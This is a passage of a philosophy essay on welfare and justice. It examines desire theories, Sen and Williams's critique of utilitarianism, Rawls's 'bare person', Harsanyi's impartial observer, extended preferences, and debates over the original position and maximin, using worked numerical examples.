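One objection is that some new desires do seem to enrich a life. A retired man who takes up the cello and comes to love it appears to gain something, although a year earlier he had no desire to play. A defender of Fehige can reply that the man already wanted absorbing things to do, or wanted not to be lonely or bored, and that the cello meets those desires. This also explains how the cello differs from the drug, since few people already have a desire that daily injections would meet. The view's implications for whole lives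 are more troubling. If satisfied desires count for nothing and frustrated ones count against a life, then a happy life with a single disappointment is bad on balance, and a world with nobody in it is better than a world full of such lives. Most people will find that harder to accept than the claim that satisfying a desire adds value.

Antifrustrationism also favors the pill over cleaning Ann's river. If only frustration counts, cleaning scores −3, for the other desires she has to give up, and the pill scores −1. A pill that made her forget the river would do just as well as one that made her like the dirt, although on the usual way of counting it would have scored −1 against 7 for cleaning. To recommend cleaning, someone who accepts Fehige's doctrine must also hold that Ann's desire for a clean river can still be frustrated after she has stopped having it.

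## The person as the place where satisfaction occurs

On some ways of counting desires, Ann is better off swallowing a pill than getting the clean river she wants. A critic may feel that counting this way overlooks Ann herself. Premise 3 of the resource charge, that a person matters only as the place where satisfaction occurs, generalizes this complaint.

Sen and Williams make a similar complaint about utilitarianism, which they say regards persons as "locations of their respective utilities". Utility can be satisfied desire or pleasure, depending on the utilitarian. Once he knows how much of it a person has, he has no further direct interest in her. Sen and Williams compare people, as utilitarianism sees them, to petrol tanks in a study of national petrol consumption, where the petrol has to be in some tank but the analyst doesn't care which.

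### What utilitarians leave out

Sen and Williams divide utilitarianism into welfarism, consequentialism (the view that actions are right or wrong because of the states of affairs they lead to), and the adding up of everyone's welfare. Each part leaves out some information about people. Suppose Farid takes Greta's bicycle, and his welfare rises from 6 to 11 while hers falls from 6 to 2.

A welfarist who compares the two situations has only these pairs of numbers, which don't record that the bicycle was Greta's. Adding each pair gives 12 and 13, which also leaves out the gap between Farid and Greta, as does averaging (6 and 6.5). A consequentialist then judges the act by the result. If the figures cover all the theft's consequences, Farid was right to take the bicycle, and it makes no difference who took what from whom.

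The desire theory of welfare supplies only the 11 and the 2, and someone who accepts it without welfarism can still condemn the theft because the bicycle belonged to Greta. In a similar example from Sen and Williams, Mr A doesn't want to read a certain book, but he wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. They deny that the stronger desire must have more moral importance, since what Ms B reads is her own affair. A desire theorist can agree, holding that Mr A loses some welfare when Ms B reads the book but has no right to be spared the loss.

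Welfarists who don't add up people's welfare are in an intermediate position. One of them might judge each situation by its worst-off member, a rule that economists adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice. He would prefer 6 and 6 to 11 and 2. Farid's gain no longer outweighs Greta's loss, so the objection to summing doesn't apply to him. But like the utilitarian, he still considers nothing about Greta except her number.

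A welfarist might object that Greta is unlike a tank, which nobody fills for its own sake. Her satisfaction matters, he could say, because it is good *for her*, and it would not matter otherwise. This is a fair objection to calling her a "place" where satisfaction occurs. But Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark report in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* that Rawls believes utilitarianism breaks Kant's rule that individuals are ends in themselves and not just means to the social good. If the welfarist would leave Greta at 2 to get a larger total, it is hard to see how he is acting for her sake.

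One of Sen and Williams's objections does apply to the desire theory itself. They object to "reduction", which means treating a person's interests, ideals, aspirations and desires as preferences that differ only in strength. A smoker can ask whether she would be better off without her craving and answer by consulting the other things she cares about, including her ideals. If she reviews her ideals too, it is unclear what she should judge them by. Rawls describes a person who would judge them by how much satisfaction they bring.

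### Rawls's bare person

In "Social Unity and Primary Goods", an essay in Sen and Williams's collection, Rawls asks what citizens would have to be like if their society settled questions of justice by comparing how satisfied they are. He considers a modest form of utilitarianism, which assumes that people can tell who is better off than whom but not by how much, and he believes much the same holds for the classical form. His argument has five steps.

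1. To compare any two people, citizens need a measure that covers everything that affects satisfaction. Rawls borrows a formula from the economist Kenneth Arrow, *w = u(x, y)*. Here *x* lists a person's circumstances, such as her property, rights and opportunities, *y* lists features of the person herself, including her talents, desires and final ends, and *w* is her overall satisfaction.
2. Since this is the public standard of justice, all citizens must rank the combinations of *x* and *y* in the same way. If one person's combination ranks above another's, everyone would rather be the higher-ranked person, complete with that person's aims and character.
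3. A citizen can therefore rise in the ranking by improving her circumstances or by changing herself. Rawls says that citizens have a "shared highest-order preference", which guides them in revising their aims and desires and even their traits of character.
4. Anyone with this preference treats her own convictions as adjustable. Rawls calls her a bare person, someone ready to take up new aims and abandon old loyalties whenever this promises more satisfaction.
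5. Justice among such people becomes a question of how to allocate "the means of satisfaction" so as to produce the most well-being. Rawls remarks that this fits the way economists think of their subject, as the study of allocating scarce resources to given ends.

Suppose Hannah is a devout scholar who has spent twenty years working on scriptural commentaries. She could stay in her post or work for a publisher, and she could keep her faith or have a painless therapy remove it. The shared ranking orders the four possible lives as follows (the ranks are invented).

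| | Keeps her faith | Loses her faith |
|---|---|---|
| Stays a scholar | 2nd | 4th |
| Works for a publisher | 3rd | 1st |

As long as Hannah believes, she is best off remaining a scholar. But the life ranked highest is the one in which she has lost her faith and works for the publisher, with better pay and no worries about sin. If she shares this ranking in Rawls's sense, she will choose the therapy and the new job now, while she still believes. She is then willing to give up her faith for a life she ranks higher, as she would give up a flat for a nicer one.

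Most believers would refuse. To Hannah, a comfortable life without God may look like a disaster, and hearing that she would be content in it may make it look worse. Rawls holds that people with definite commitments must judge other ways of life by those commitments. He imagines a society in which some citizens love nature and contemplation while others love risk and rivalry, and each group finds the other's way of life distasteful. The two groups have no common basis for ranking everyone's lives, so Rawls would have them compare their shares of liberties, income and other things that everyone needs.

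The bare person fits the word "consumer" in premise 3, but while ordinary consumers choose goods to suit their tastes, she chooses her tastes as well. Arrow himself disliked this result. In a passage that Rawls quotes, he wrote that reducing an individual to a list of qualities is "denying his individuality in a deep sense", though he was not very sure about defending this feeling.

Rawls doesn't claim to have shown that utilitarianism is false or incoherent. He thinks the bare person makes psychological sense only to a hedonist such as Sidgwick, who can tell people to choose whichever life has the largest balance of agreeable feeling. This limits the argument's force against the desire theory. Hannah wants to serve God, not to have agreeable feelings, and the therapy would leave that desire unsatisfied while giving her others that are easier to satisfy. Ann's pill raised the same question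 of whether a person gains by such an exchange, and a theorist who counts only present desires can tell Hannah to refuse the therapy.

### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi was more confident about comparing people. On his account, a moral judgement about two social arrangements is the choice an imagined impartial observer would make if she had an equal chance of being anyone in them, with that person's tastes and circumstances. With Farid and Greta, she can expect a welfare of 6 if the bicycle stays where it is and (11 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6.5 if Farid takes it, so she prefers the theft. In general, she prefers the arrangement with the highest average welfare. Rawls also imagines people choosing without knowing their own place, but he gives priority to the worst off.

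Her calculation makes sense only if the 11 and the 2 are on the same scale. Harsanyi explains how they can be in his essay in Sen and Williams's collection. To judge how much a friend would enjoy a plate of fish, a person imagines eating it with the friend's tastes and upbringing, and sets aside his own dislike of seafood. This relies on what Harsanyi calls the similarity postulate, the assumption that people's basic psychological reactions are much the same after proper allowance for differences in taste, education and so on. Harsanyi admits that no observation can test this directly, since nobody has access to other people's feelings. But people rely on the same postulate when they assume that others have feelings at all, and he thinks it illogical to accept it for that purpose and reject it for comparing satisfactions. Such comparisons are also often unavoidable, as when a family has one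 nut left at the end of a trip and somebody must decide who needs it most.

The nut is a good example for Harsanyi because people's reactions to hunger are so alike. Hannah and a contented atheist may react to hunger in the same way, and each may know exactly how content the other is, yet they can still disagree about which of their lives is better to have. The similarity postulate concerns how people react to things and doesn't settle how much those reactions matter. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, agree that Harsanyi sometimes seems to be thinking of felt satisfaction and not of whether people get what they prefer. That gives some support to Rawls's suspicion that only a hedonist can make sense of the shared ranking.

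A better defence of Harsanyi is that a method of comparing people doesn't have to describe what they are. A mother who gives the last nut to the hungriest child ranks her children by hunger without deciding that there is nothing more to them. Harsanyi says that people may take up the impartial attitude only in "possibly very rare" moments, and follow their personal preferences the rest of the time. Hannah could therefore agree that public money should go to the least satisfied, accept her own place on the scale for that purpose, and still go home to pray.

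Harsanyi has a second argument for utilitarianism that doesn't use the imagined chooser, so nobody has to imagine being anyone else. He assumes that people's personal and moral preferences are rational, that an outcome is morally better if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the opposite, and that everyone counts equally. From these assumptions he derives a moral ranking of outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. He still needs a common scale, because counting people equally has no clear meaning unless their utilities are in the same units.

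Rawls could answer that his citizens use the scale for more than dividing public money. Because they regard satisfaction as the one rational good, they also use it to judge how well their own lives are going. This is a reasonable answer to a utilitarian who holds that view, but it doesn't work against a desire theorist. If Hannah understands what the therapy would do and still prefers her life as a believer, then on the desire theory that life is better for her, and a public ranking that places it second is wrong about her welfare. The desire theory therefore conflicts with the shared ranking unless Hannah already has the preferences of a bare person.

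The first step of Rawls's argument also assumes more than many comparisons require. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models such comparisons as an incomplete ordering that ranks some pairs but not others. Citizens could then agree that a starving man is worse off than Hannah without deciding whether she is worse off than a contented publisher. A utilitarian who wants the greatest total will often need the comparisons that such an ordering leaves open, but someone who mainly wants to relieve obvious deprivation can usually do without them.

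### Extended preferences and Broome's objection

But a desire theorist who rejects the shared ranking needs another way to compare how well off people are. Greaves and Lederman give the example of Makena, who prefers meat to fish, and Laurence, who prefers fish to meat. We can infer from these preferences which meal is better for each of them, but not whether Makena with her meat is better off than Laurence with his fish. Yet some comparisons between people are plainly true. In a companion paper, Greaves and Lederman note that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and that the difference between them was greater than the difference an extra scoop of ice cream makes to a child.

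Harsanyi and Arrow hoped to make such comparisons using *extended preferences*, which are preferences between being one person, with that person's tastes and circumstances, and being another. Someone might prefer being Makena, who loves meat and is eating it, to being Laurence, who loves fish and is eating it. If everybody had the same extended preferences, those preferences would amount to Rawls's shared highest-order preference, and anyone could use them to compare any two people.

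But people seem to disagree about which lives they would rather have. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, whom both Rawls and Broome quote, argued that the disagreement is only apparent. If two people's preferences differ, something must have caused the difference. He thought their preferences would be the same once the descriptions of the lives they are comparing included that cause. Harsanyi made a similar argument.

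Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, explains the mistake with a simple case. Suppose a person's taste for comfort (*c*) over excitement (*e*) grows with her age (*t*), and the formula *U* = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e* represents her preferences. At 20 she gives excitement four times as much weight as comfort, and at 80 the weights are reversed. Multiplying the formula by 100/*t* gives *V* = log *c* + (100/*t* − 1) log *e*. At any given age, *V* ranks every combination of comfort and excitement exactly as *U* does, so it represents her preferences equally well. The table shows *U* and *V* for someone with 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, using base-10 logarithms.

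| Age | *U* | *V* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 80 | 1.8 | 2.25 |

We can't infer from *U* that she would like to be old, or from *V* that she would hate it. Age causes her preferences between comfort and excitement. She may well also have preferences between ages, but the formulas contain no information about them.

Broome finds the same confusion in the argument for shared extended preferences. If psychologists knew every cause of people's preferences, they could write one formula that applied to everybody. But the formula would represent a different ranking for each set of causes, not one ranking that everyone shares. Thinking about a cause of their preferences also doesn't free people from its influence. Broome would rather be an academic, with an academic's values and working conditions, than a financial adviser with an adviser's values and income, and he expects the adviser to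 prefer the reverse. Similarly, Hannah's upbringing made her devout, and she will still consider the publisher's life as a believer even if someone adds a secular upbringing to its description.

This removes one of the main reasons to expect a shared highest-order preference, and so one reason to think that preference theorists must treat people as bare persons. But Broome considers another argument, which doesn't depend on causes. If an atheist took on all of Hannah's characteristics, nothing of his own personality would be left. Her life would therefore be exactly as good for him as it is for her, and the same is true for anyone else. Broome accepts this much. The argument's next premise is that people prefer one life to another exactly when it would be better for them, and its conclusion is that everyone's extended preferences must agree.

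Broome rejects the added premise, arguing that Hannah can't be better off than Farid just because some third person would rather be Hannah. The premise might still hold if welfare were independent of preferences and people's preferences only reflected it, but then only rational and well-informed preferences would be reliable guides to welfare. The academic and the adviser disagree because they value different things, and neither has to be irrational or ignorant. Broome doubts there is any fact about which of their lives is better.

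Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, argues that since people's welfare can be compared, and preferences can't provide the comparisons, information about welfare must also come from somewhere else. This is awkward for a desire theorist, because if she accepts the objection that helps her avoid the bare person, she loses the most developed account of how to compare one person's welfare with another's.

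### Extended preferences without a shared ranking

Some later philosophers have kept extended preferences but given up the idea that everyone has the same ones. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, also gives up Harsanyi's appeal to empathy. An observer can't fully put himself in another person's place if she has features that matter to her welfare and that he could not acquire without becoming someone else. Adler proposes sympathy instead, an attitude of care and concern for the people whose lives the observer is ranking. Different observers may rank lives differently, and the comparison comes from all their rankings together.

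A critic of premise 3 can appeal to sympathy. An observer who ranks lives out of concern for Hannah treats her as someone to care about, and Hannah doesn't have to be willing to exchange her life for a better one. But Greaves and Lederman argue that Adler's extended preferences, at least those between different people's lives, are really beliefs about who is better off. If they are right, a desire theorist can't use these preferences to explain what being better off is.

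Greaves and Lederman think that genuine extended preferences are possible. But Makena can't be Laurence, so it is puzzling what she wants when she wants to be him. They compare a story by the philosopher John Perry, who knew that someone in the supermarket was spilling sugar but didn't realise that it was him. He straightened the sack in his cart because he came to believe that he himself was making the mess. A belief about one's own place in the world thus differs from a belief about what the world is like, and preferences can differ in the same way. Greaves and Lederman represent the objects of extended preferences as pairs of a possible world and a person in it. Makena can know who she is and still rank the pair with Laurence above the pair with herself, just as a sick person can prefer to be well.

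So Hannah can have extended preferences without becoming a bare person. Difficulties arise when a theorist tries to measure welfare with them. Suppose that Olga, an academic, and Neil, a banker, each prefer policy A to policy B for their own lives. Suppose also that everybody, including the two of them, would rather be Olga under B than Neil under A, and would rather be Neil under B than Olga under A. If welfare follows people's preferences about their own lives, and also follows any extended preference that everyone shares, then:

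- Olga is better off under A than under B;
- Olga under B is better off than Neil under A;
- Neil is better off under A than under B;
- Neil under B is better off than Olga under A.

The comparisons form a circle, so Olga under A would have to be better off than herself. A theorist could prevent this by requiring everyone to accept Neil's own preferences about Neil's life, and likewise for everyone else. But Olga may think so little of a banker's desires that she wants them frustrated if she ever comes to have them. Hannah might similarly hope that if she ever lost her faith and longed for luxury, she would not get it. Greaves and Lederman see nothing irrational or ill-informed in such preferences, in the usual sense of those words.

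They consider two stricter understandings. One requires informed people to know who is better off than whom and never to prefer the worse life. Everyone must then follow Neil's preferences about Neil's life, but if people may still disagree about whether to be Olga or Neil, neither is better off than the other. In a whole country, one person who regarded education as a curse could prevent an educated life from counting as better than someone else's less educated life. The other understanding requires informed and rational people to agree about everything. Then nobody can work out one person's informed preferences without also working out everybody else's, and the explanation becomes circular: a life is better because rational people prefer it, and they count as rational because they prefer the better life.

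A theorist who allows the disagreement to continue has the further problem of combining many different extended preferences into one ranking. In their companion paper, Greaves and Lederman recommend looking for methods that violate Arrow's condition that the combined ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two. But they conclude overall that extended preferences are not a promising basis for comparing welfare.

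They briefly suggest two alternatives. One is to compare where people's lives fall in their own rankings. If there were ten possible lives, numbered from the worst (1) to the best (10), and Hannah had her 9th while Neil had his 6th, Hannah would be better off. Nobody would need a preference about being Hannah or Neil. Its weakness is that a man who hardly minds which life he gets would receive the same 10 for his favourite as a woman who cares passionately about hers. The other is to treat the strength of desires as a basic fact that can be the same or differ between people. That allows for the difference between the man and the woman, but its defenders have yet to explain what makes one person's desire as strong as another's. With either method, Hannah ranks the life without faith by her own values, and she can rank it last.

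## The original position and the chooser behind the veil

Hannah can rank the life without faith last because she knows what she believes. She would not know this in the original position, the imagined choice from which Rawls derives his principles of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition 1999, first published 1971), Rawls asks what principles people would agree on if none of them knew their religion, their talents or their place in society. He complained that utilitarianism makes citizens into bare persons, with no fixed commitments. But people who don't know any of their aims, and who compare societies by what they could expect to get from each, look rather like customers choosing a supplier. The resource charge may therefore apply to Rawls too.

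### What the parties know and want

Rawls calls the people who make this choice the parties. They have to agree on principles for the basic structure of their society, which includes its constitution, its economy and the family. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their class, race, gender, intelligence, religion or attitude to risk, or how rich their society is. They do know general facts about psychology, economics and the other sciences, and that resources are moderately scarce.

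The veil prevents people from using a strong position to get better terms. In John Locke's version of the social contract, people know everything about themselves. The likely result is that women, and men without enough property, agree to give up their political rights in return for the benefits of government. Rawls thinks this shows that the terms are unfair. A man who doesn't know whether he owns property can't hold out for a rule that only property owners may vote.

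Like Rawls's parties, Harsanyi's impartial observer doesn't know who she is, but she knows everyone's desires and wants to satisfy them as far as possible on average. Rawls's parties don't know anybody's desires. He leaves this information out because people's desires may result from the same institutions that the parties have to assess. In a segregated society, for example, many people may want segregation to continue, and an observer who gives equal consideration to all desires has to count theirs. In a utilitarian theory, people first make their plans of life and society then tries to fulfil as much of them as possible, whereas in Rawls's theory people first agree on principles and then make plans that fit them.

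The parties don't try to benefit one another, but they aren't necessarily selfish. Rawls compares them to trustees, each of whom does the best she can for the person she represents. That person may care about her children, her church or a river more than about her own comfort. The parties also don't envy one another, so they wouldn't give up anything just to stop others from having more.

A trustee who doesn't know her client's aims can still ask for things that are useful for almost any aim. Rawls calls these primary goods. They are income and wealth, rights, liberties and opportunities, the powers that come with a job or an office, and the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that help people to respect themselves. In *A Theory of Justice*, he assumes that the parties want more of these goods rather than less. From 1980 onwards, he explained this by giving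 the parties three higher-order interests. One is to succeed in whatever plan of life they turn out to have. The other two are to develop and use what he calls the moral powers, which are the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of what is good, and the capacity for a sense of justice.

Rawls argues that the parties would agree on two principles:

1. Everyone has the same fully adequate set of basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, free speech and the right to vote.
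2. Social and economic inequalities must attach to positions that are open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and they must benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. The part about the least advantaged is the *difference principle*.

The basic liberties take priority over fair opportunity, and fair opportunity over the difference principle. For instance, a government may not restrict free speech in order to raise the incomes of the poor.

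### Three ways to choose between two societies

Suppose the parties are comparing two societies with the same liberties and opportunities. Each has three classes of equal size that differ only in income and wealth. The figures in the table are invented and show each person's share of primary goods. The rank-weighted total is 0.6 times the lowest share, plus 0.3 times the middle share, plus 0.1 times the highest.

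| | Worst position | Middle position | Best position | Average | Rank-weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter society | 4 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Steeper society | 2 | 10 | 18 | 10 | 6.0 |

A party who follows the maximin rule compares only the worst positions, so she picks the flatter society, where the worst position is 4 rather than 2. If she goes by the average, she picks the steeper one, 10 against 8. If she weights positions by rank, she picks the flatter society again, 6.4 against 6.0, even though she takes every position into account.

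These figures measure people's shares, not their utility. A person with 18 may be less happy than a person with 10, and may satisfy fewer of her desires. A utilitarian like Harsanyi would therefore have to convert the shares into utilities before averaging them, which can change the result. If each person's utility were the base-10 logarithm of her share, the more equal society would have the higher average, 0.87 against 0.85, because an extra unit adds more utility for someone who has little. So a utilitarian and a follower of maximin may agree about which society is better, but the utilitarian has to know how much satisfaction people get from what they have.

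Rawls recommends maximin for special cases rather than ordinary decisions. He thinks it rational to follow the rule when three conditions hold: the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, the option with the best minimum is acceptable and she cares relatively little about gaining more, and the other options could turn out to be intolerable. He later relied mainly on the second and third conditions. In his view, the original position meets them because the parties choose once and for all, and because the principle of utility guarantees them neither liberty nor a decent income. Hannah's trustee would be reckless to risk Hannah's freedom of worship for a chance of higher pay. Rawls says someone willing to take this risk doesn't understand what it is to have conscientious beliefs.

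This is a good argument for the basic liberties, but it doesn't clearly favour the flatter society in the table. Both societies have freedom of worship. If a share of 2 is enough for a decent life, the steeper society has no intolerable positions, and a party might reasonably want a chance at a share of 18. The argument therefore supports a guaranteed minimum better than it supports the difference principle. Rawls had other reasons for the principle. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he insists that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he offers to defend the standard without relying on the rule.

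### Harsanyi's counterexamples

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) attacks both the rule and the standard. He argues against the rule by imagining someone in New York who can have a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job she has to fly, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, she must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much she wants the other job. Someone who lived by the rule could never cross a street or get married. Harsanyi thinks the parties should instead reason like his impartial observer and choose whatever gives them the highest expected utility.

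Rawls can answer that the job offer doesn't meet his conditions, since the traveller can estimate the risk and cares a great deal about what she would gain. Harsanyi concedes that following maximin is sometimes reasonable, but he believes this is so only where maximising expected utility would lead to much the same result. That may be true of freedom of worship, since a utilitarian party will also insist on it if losing it would be terrible enough. Rawls and Harsanyi would still disagree about whether Hannah's freedom should depend on the result of that calculation.

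Harsanyi uses moral examples to argue against the difference principle. In one, a doctor has enough of an antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. With the drug, one patient, who is otherwise healthy, would recover completely, while the other, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. Harsanyi says that under the difference principle the cancer patient would get the drug because he is worse off, even though it would do the other patient much more good. In another example, a society must choose between teaching higher mathematics to a gifted student who longs to learn it and giving a severely disabled person training that would barely help him.

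But Rawls designed his principle for the basic structure of a society, not for a doctor with two patients, and it identifies the worst-off people by their shares of primary goods. If both patients have the same liberties, opportunities and income, the principle doesn't treat the one with cancer as worse off. The example therefore doesn't refute Rawls, but it does show a weakness in his index, since a man can be dying without being counted as worse off. Harsanyi also has a more general objection that doesn't depend on the index. Wherever the difference principle applies, a tiny gain for the worst-off class outweighs any loss to everybody above it, as long as they remain better off than that class.

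Rawls defends this priority by appealing to Kant's rule about treating people as ends. Harsanyi calls this a forced reading of Kant, because using someone as a means normally involves using his body or his abilities, and the doctor who gives the drug to one patient isn't using the other. He adds that if refusing someone a small benefit for the sake of another person's large one did count as using him, refusing the large benefit for the sake of the small one would be even worse. He is right about the two patients, but the classes in the steeper society differ from them. The people who have 2 presumably work in the economy that provides others with 18, so the others do use their abilities. Whether the arrangement is unfair to the people who have 2 is still open, but they have a complaint that the patient who doesn't get the drug lacks.

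### Buchak's rank weights and Weithman's reply

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) looks for a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. She keeps Harsanyi's assumption that the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, but lets the chooser be cautious. Such a chooser starts with what she is sure to get, then adds each possible gain, weighted by less than its probability. In one of Buchak's examples, which Weithman (2025) cites in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, the weight is the square of the probability.

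The chooser weights each possible gain by the square of its probability. In the flatter society, she is sure of 4 and has a two-thirds chance of 6 more, so she values it at 4 + (6 × 4/9) = 6.67. In the steeper society, she is sure of 2 and has a two-thirds chance of at least 8 more and a one-third chance of a further 8, so she values it at 2 + (8 × 4/9) + (8 × 1/9) = 6.44. This is the same as multiplying the positions, from worst to best, by about 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, so the weights in the table are those of a slightly more cautious person.

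Buchak holds that people choosing for someone whose attitude to risk they don't know should be as cautious as is reasonable. The parties are in that situation, so she concludes that a fair society gives more weight to the interests of the relatively worse off, but some weight to everybody's. If the worst position in the steeper society rose from 2 to 3, maximin would still favour the flatter society by 4 to 3, but the rank weights in the table would now favour the steeper one by 6.6 to 6.4. Her view therefore avoids Harsanyi's complaint about tiny gains for the worst off.

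Buchak lets utility stand for whatever measures the value of an outcome to a person, so she can use Rawls's index as it is. Weithman's objection concerns class sizes. The calculation above used three classes of equal size. If 60 per cent of people had the best position and 20 per cent had each of the others, the chooser who squares probabilities would value the flatter society at 7.84 and the steeper one at 10, and her preference would reverse. Buchak's parties therefore have to know the class sizes, which make no difference under maximin.

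Weithman doubts that the parties could predict what classes a society would have. One of their options is a society that maximises average utility. To predict its classes, they would have to know what wages would fill all the necessary jobs, which depends on how much people value their leisure, how they react to what their neighbours earn, and how well the labour market works.

Buchak's parties wouldn't need this information if they would always prefer the society with the highest rank-weighted total. They could then adopt the principle of maximising that total and leave later legislators to find out the class sizes. But Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that a chooser who weighs outcomes in Buchak's way can favour policies that are certain to lead to worse distributions. In an invented example, two people's shares depend on which policy their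 government adopts and on a fact about the economy that is equally likely to turn out well or badly.

| | If the economy does badly | If the economy does well |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal policy | 0 and 10 | 20 and 20 |
| Equal policy | 3 and 3 | 21 and 21 |

Squaring the probabilities gives the worse-off of two people a weight of three-quarters. The rank-weighted total favours the equal policy by 3 to 2.5 if the economy does badly and by 21 to 20 if it does well. But a chooser who knows neither her identity nor the state of the economy faces four equally likely outcomes under each policy, and she values the unequal policy at 8.1 and the equal one at 7.5. She would therefore have a reason to reject the principle that Buchak expects her to adopt, so what the parties know about their society matters to Buchak's argument.

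Buchak answers the worry about information differently. She asks what would follow if somebody could predict class sizes, even if nobody can. Knowing them wouldn't tempt a party to favour herself, so Buchak sees no reason to keep them from her. Weithman replies that the veil has purposes besides impartiality. Class sizes depend on particular facts about a society, including unequal bargaining power in its labour market, and some of these facts may be unjust. If the parties take these facts as given when choosing principles, people can't use the principles to criticise them. He also thinks that if different principles suited different societies, some deeper principle would have to explain why.

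Rawls left out people's desires for the same reason, and it is a persuasive one for principles that are supposed to be fundamental. Weithman allows that Buchak's method may still be right for narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources. His reply also shows how much the design of the veil depends on moral views that Rawls held before any choice was made behind it.

### A contract that nobody made

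If the veil already contains so much morality, the agreement behind it may seem unimportant. Dworkin (1973), in *The Original Position*, grants for the sake of argument that the parties would choose Rawls's two principles, and asks why this should matter to anyone else. A hypothetical contract, he writes, "is no contract at all". If he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value, it would still be unfair to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday, after he has learned its value. Similarly, a talented person might have agreed to the difference principle before she knew about her talents, but this gives nobody a reason to hold her to it now.

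It also doesn't help to say that the principles would have been in her interest when she was ignorant. Before a race, it may be in a man's interest to sell his ticket on a long shot for twice what he paid. That doesn't make it fair to take the ticket from him at that price when the horse is about to win.

Dworkin does think that imagined agreements can help people see what is fair. Two people are playing poker and discover in the middle of a hand that a card is missing. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other, who is about to win, refuses. We might naturally tell him that he would have agreed to abandon it if they had discussed the matter before playing. This is a good point, but only because abandoning the hand is obviously fair.

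Rawls uses the original position in much the same way. In a passage that Dworkin himself quotes, Rawls says people should care about a hypothetical agreement because the conditions of the choice are ones his readers already accept, or would accept after reflection. Rawls later called the position a "device of representation". It represents the conditions he considers fair for choosing principles and the reasons he thinks people may rely on in arguing about them. Dworkin's objection is therefore correct, but Rawls doesn't need the claim it refutes.

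A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Thomas Pogge's book on Rawls suggests that the parties in the original position may have become superfluous. If the two moral powers matter as much as Rawls came to believe, he could argue directly that a just society must let people develop and use them. Otherwise, the parties' interest in them proves nothing. The original position can still help someone notice when her own interests are biasing her judgment. A landlord who sincerely believes that rent controls are unjust might ask himself whether he would think so if he didn't know he was a landlord. But he first has to agree that his being a landlord is irrelevant.

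### Whether the self comes before its ends

Michael Sandel objects in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982) that the original position depends on a false idea of what a person is. The parties are supposed to be able to choose without any particular aims or attachments, which suggests a self that exists prior to its ends and picks them from the outside. Hannah doesn't seem to have acquired her faith that way. She grew up with it, and without it she might not know who she was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the related criticism that nobody can rationally choose ethical principles without knowing her main purposes in life.

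Rawls gave Sandel some grounds for this reading. He writes that the parties think of themselves as "beings who can and do choose their final ends", and that they regard moral personality as the fundamental aspect of the self. But in the same chapter he says people can't decide at a given moment to change their system of ends. They act from the desires they have now, and these change only gradually. So he doesn't think actual people are like the parties.

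As a device of representation, the original position needn't imply anything about what people are. A mathematician ignores her religion when she checks a proof, and nobody concludes that her real self has no religion. Similarly, Hannah can enter the original position without forgetting her faith, by leaving it out of her argument when she asks whether a law is fair. In *Justice As Fairness: Political, Not Metaphysical* (1985), Rawls says that a public conception of justice should be as independent as possible of controversial philosophical doctrines, which presumably include theories of the self.

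This also answers most of the complaint that the parties choose a society from outside it. In the last paragraph of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says that to look at one's society from the original position is to see it from the perspective of eternity. He describes this perspective as a way of thinking and feeling that people can adopt within the world, each from her own standpoint, and not as a view "from a certain place beyond the world". The parties are outside every society, but they are hypothetical, and everyone who has used them to reason has been a citizen of some country.

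People can choose the conditions for pursuing their purposes without knowing what all those purposes are. Almost anyone has a reason to want personal security, and anyone who may turn out to have a religion has a reason to want freedom to practise it.

The parties also differ from bare persons, who give up their convictions whenever they expect more satisfaction from different ones. The parties want to protect people's *capacity* to revise their convictions, but protecting that capacity gives nobody a reason to revise them. In a society that follows Rawls's principles, Hannah may leave her faith if she stops believing in it, but nothing in those principles implies that she should leave because she would be more content without it.

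A more modest form of Sandel's objection survives. The requirement to leave one's faith out of arguments about justice is a moral one, and some believers reject it because they think God's will is relevant to what is just. Some religious communities also value obedience and don't want their children to develop the capacity to revise their beliefs. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Pogge answers that people with very different aims can recognise the higher-order interests as common ground, since nearly everyone wants to succeed in her aims and the other two interests are a means to this or a part of it. That will convince people who think they might be wrong about what is good, but a community that is certain of its way of life may see the capacity for revision as a danger.

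### Whose way of life primary goods suit

*Rawls's Instrumentalism*, by Piper, summarises a similar complaint about primary goods from Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz. Nagel argued that the idea of primary goods favours individualistic ways of life over those that depend on particular relations between people. The parties might commit themselves to arrangements that violate their deepest convictions, and discover this only when the veil lifts. Schwartz argued that if the parties prefer more wealth to less, they will create a society built on that preference, and a woman who then discovers that she is a socialist could not accept that society.

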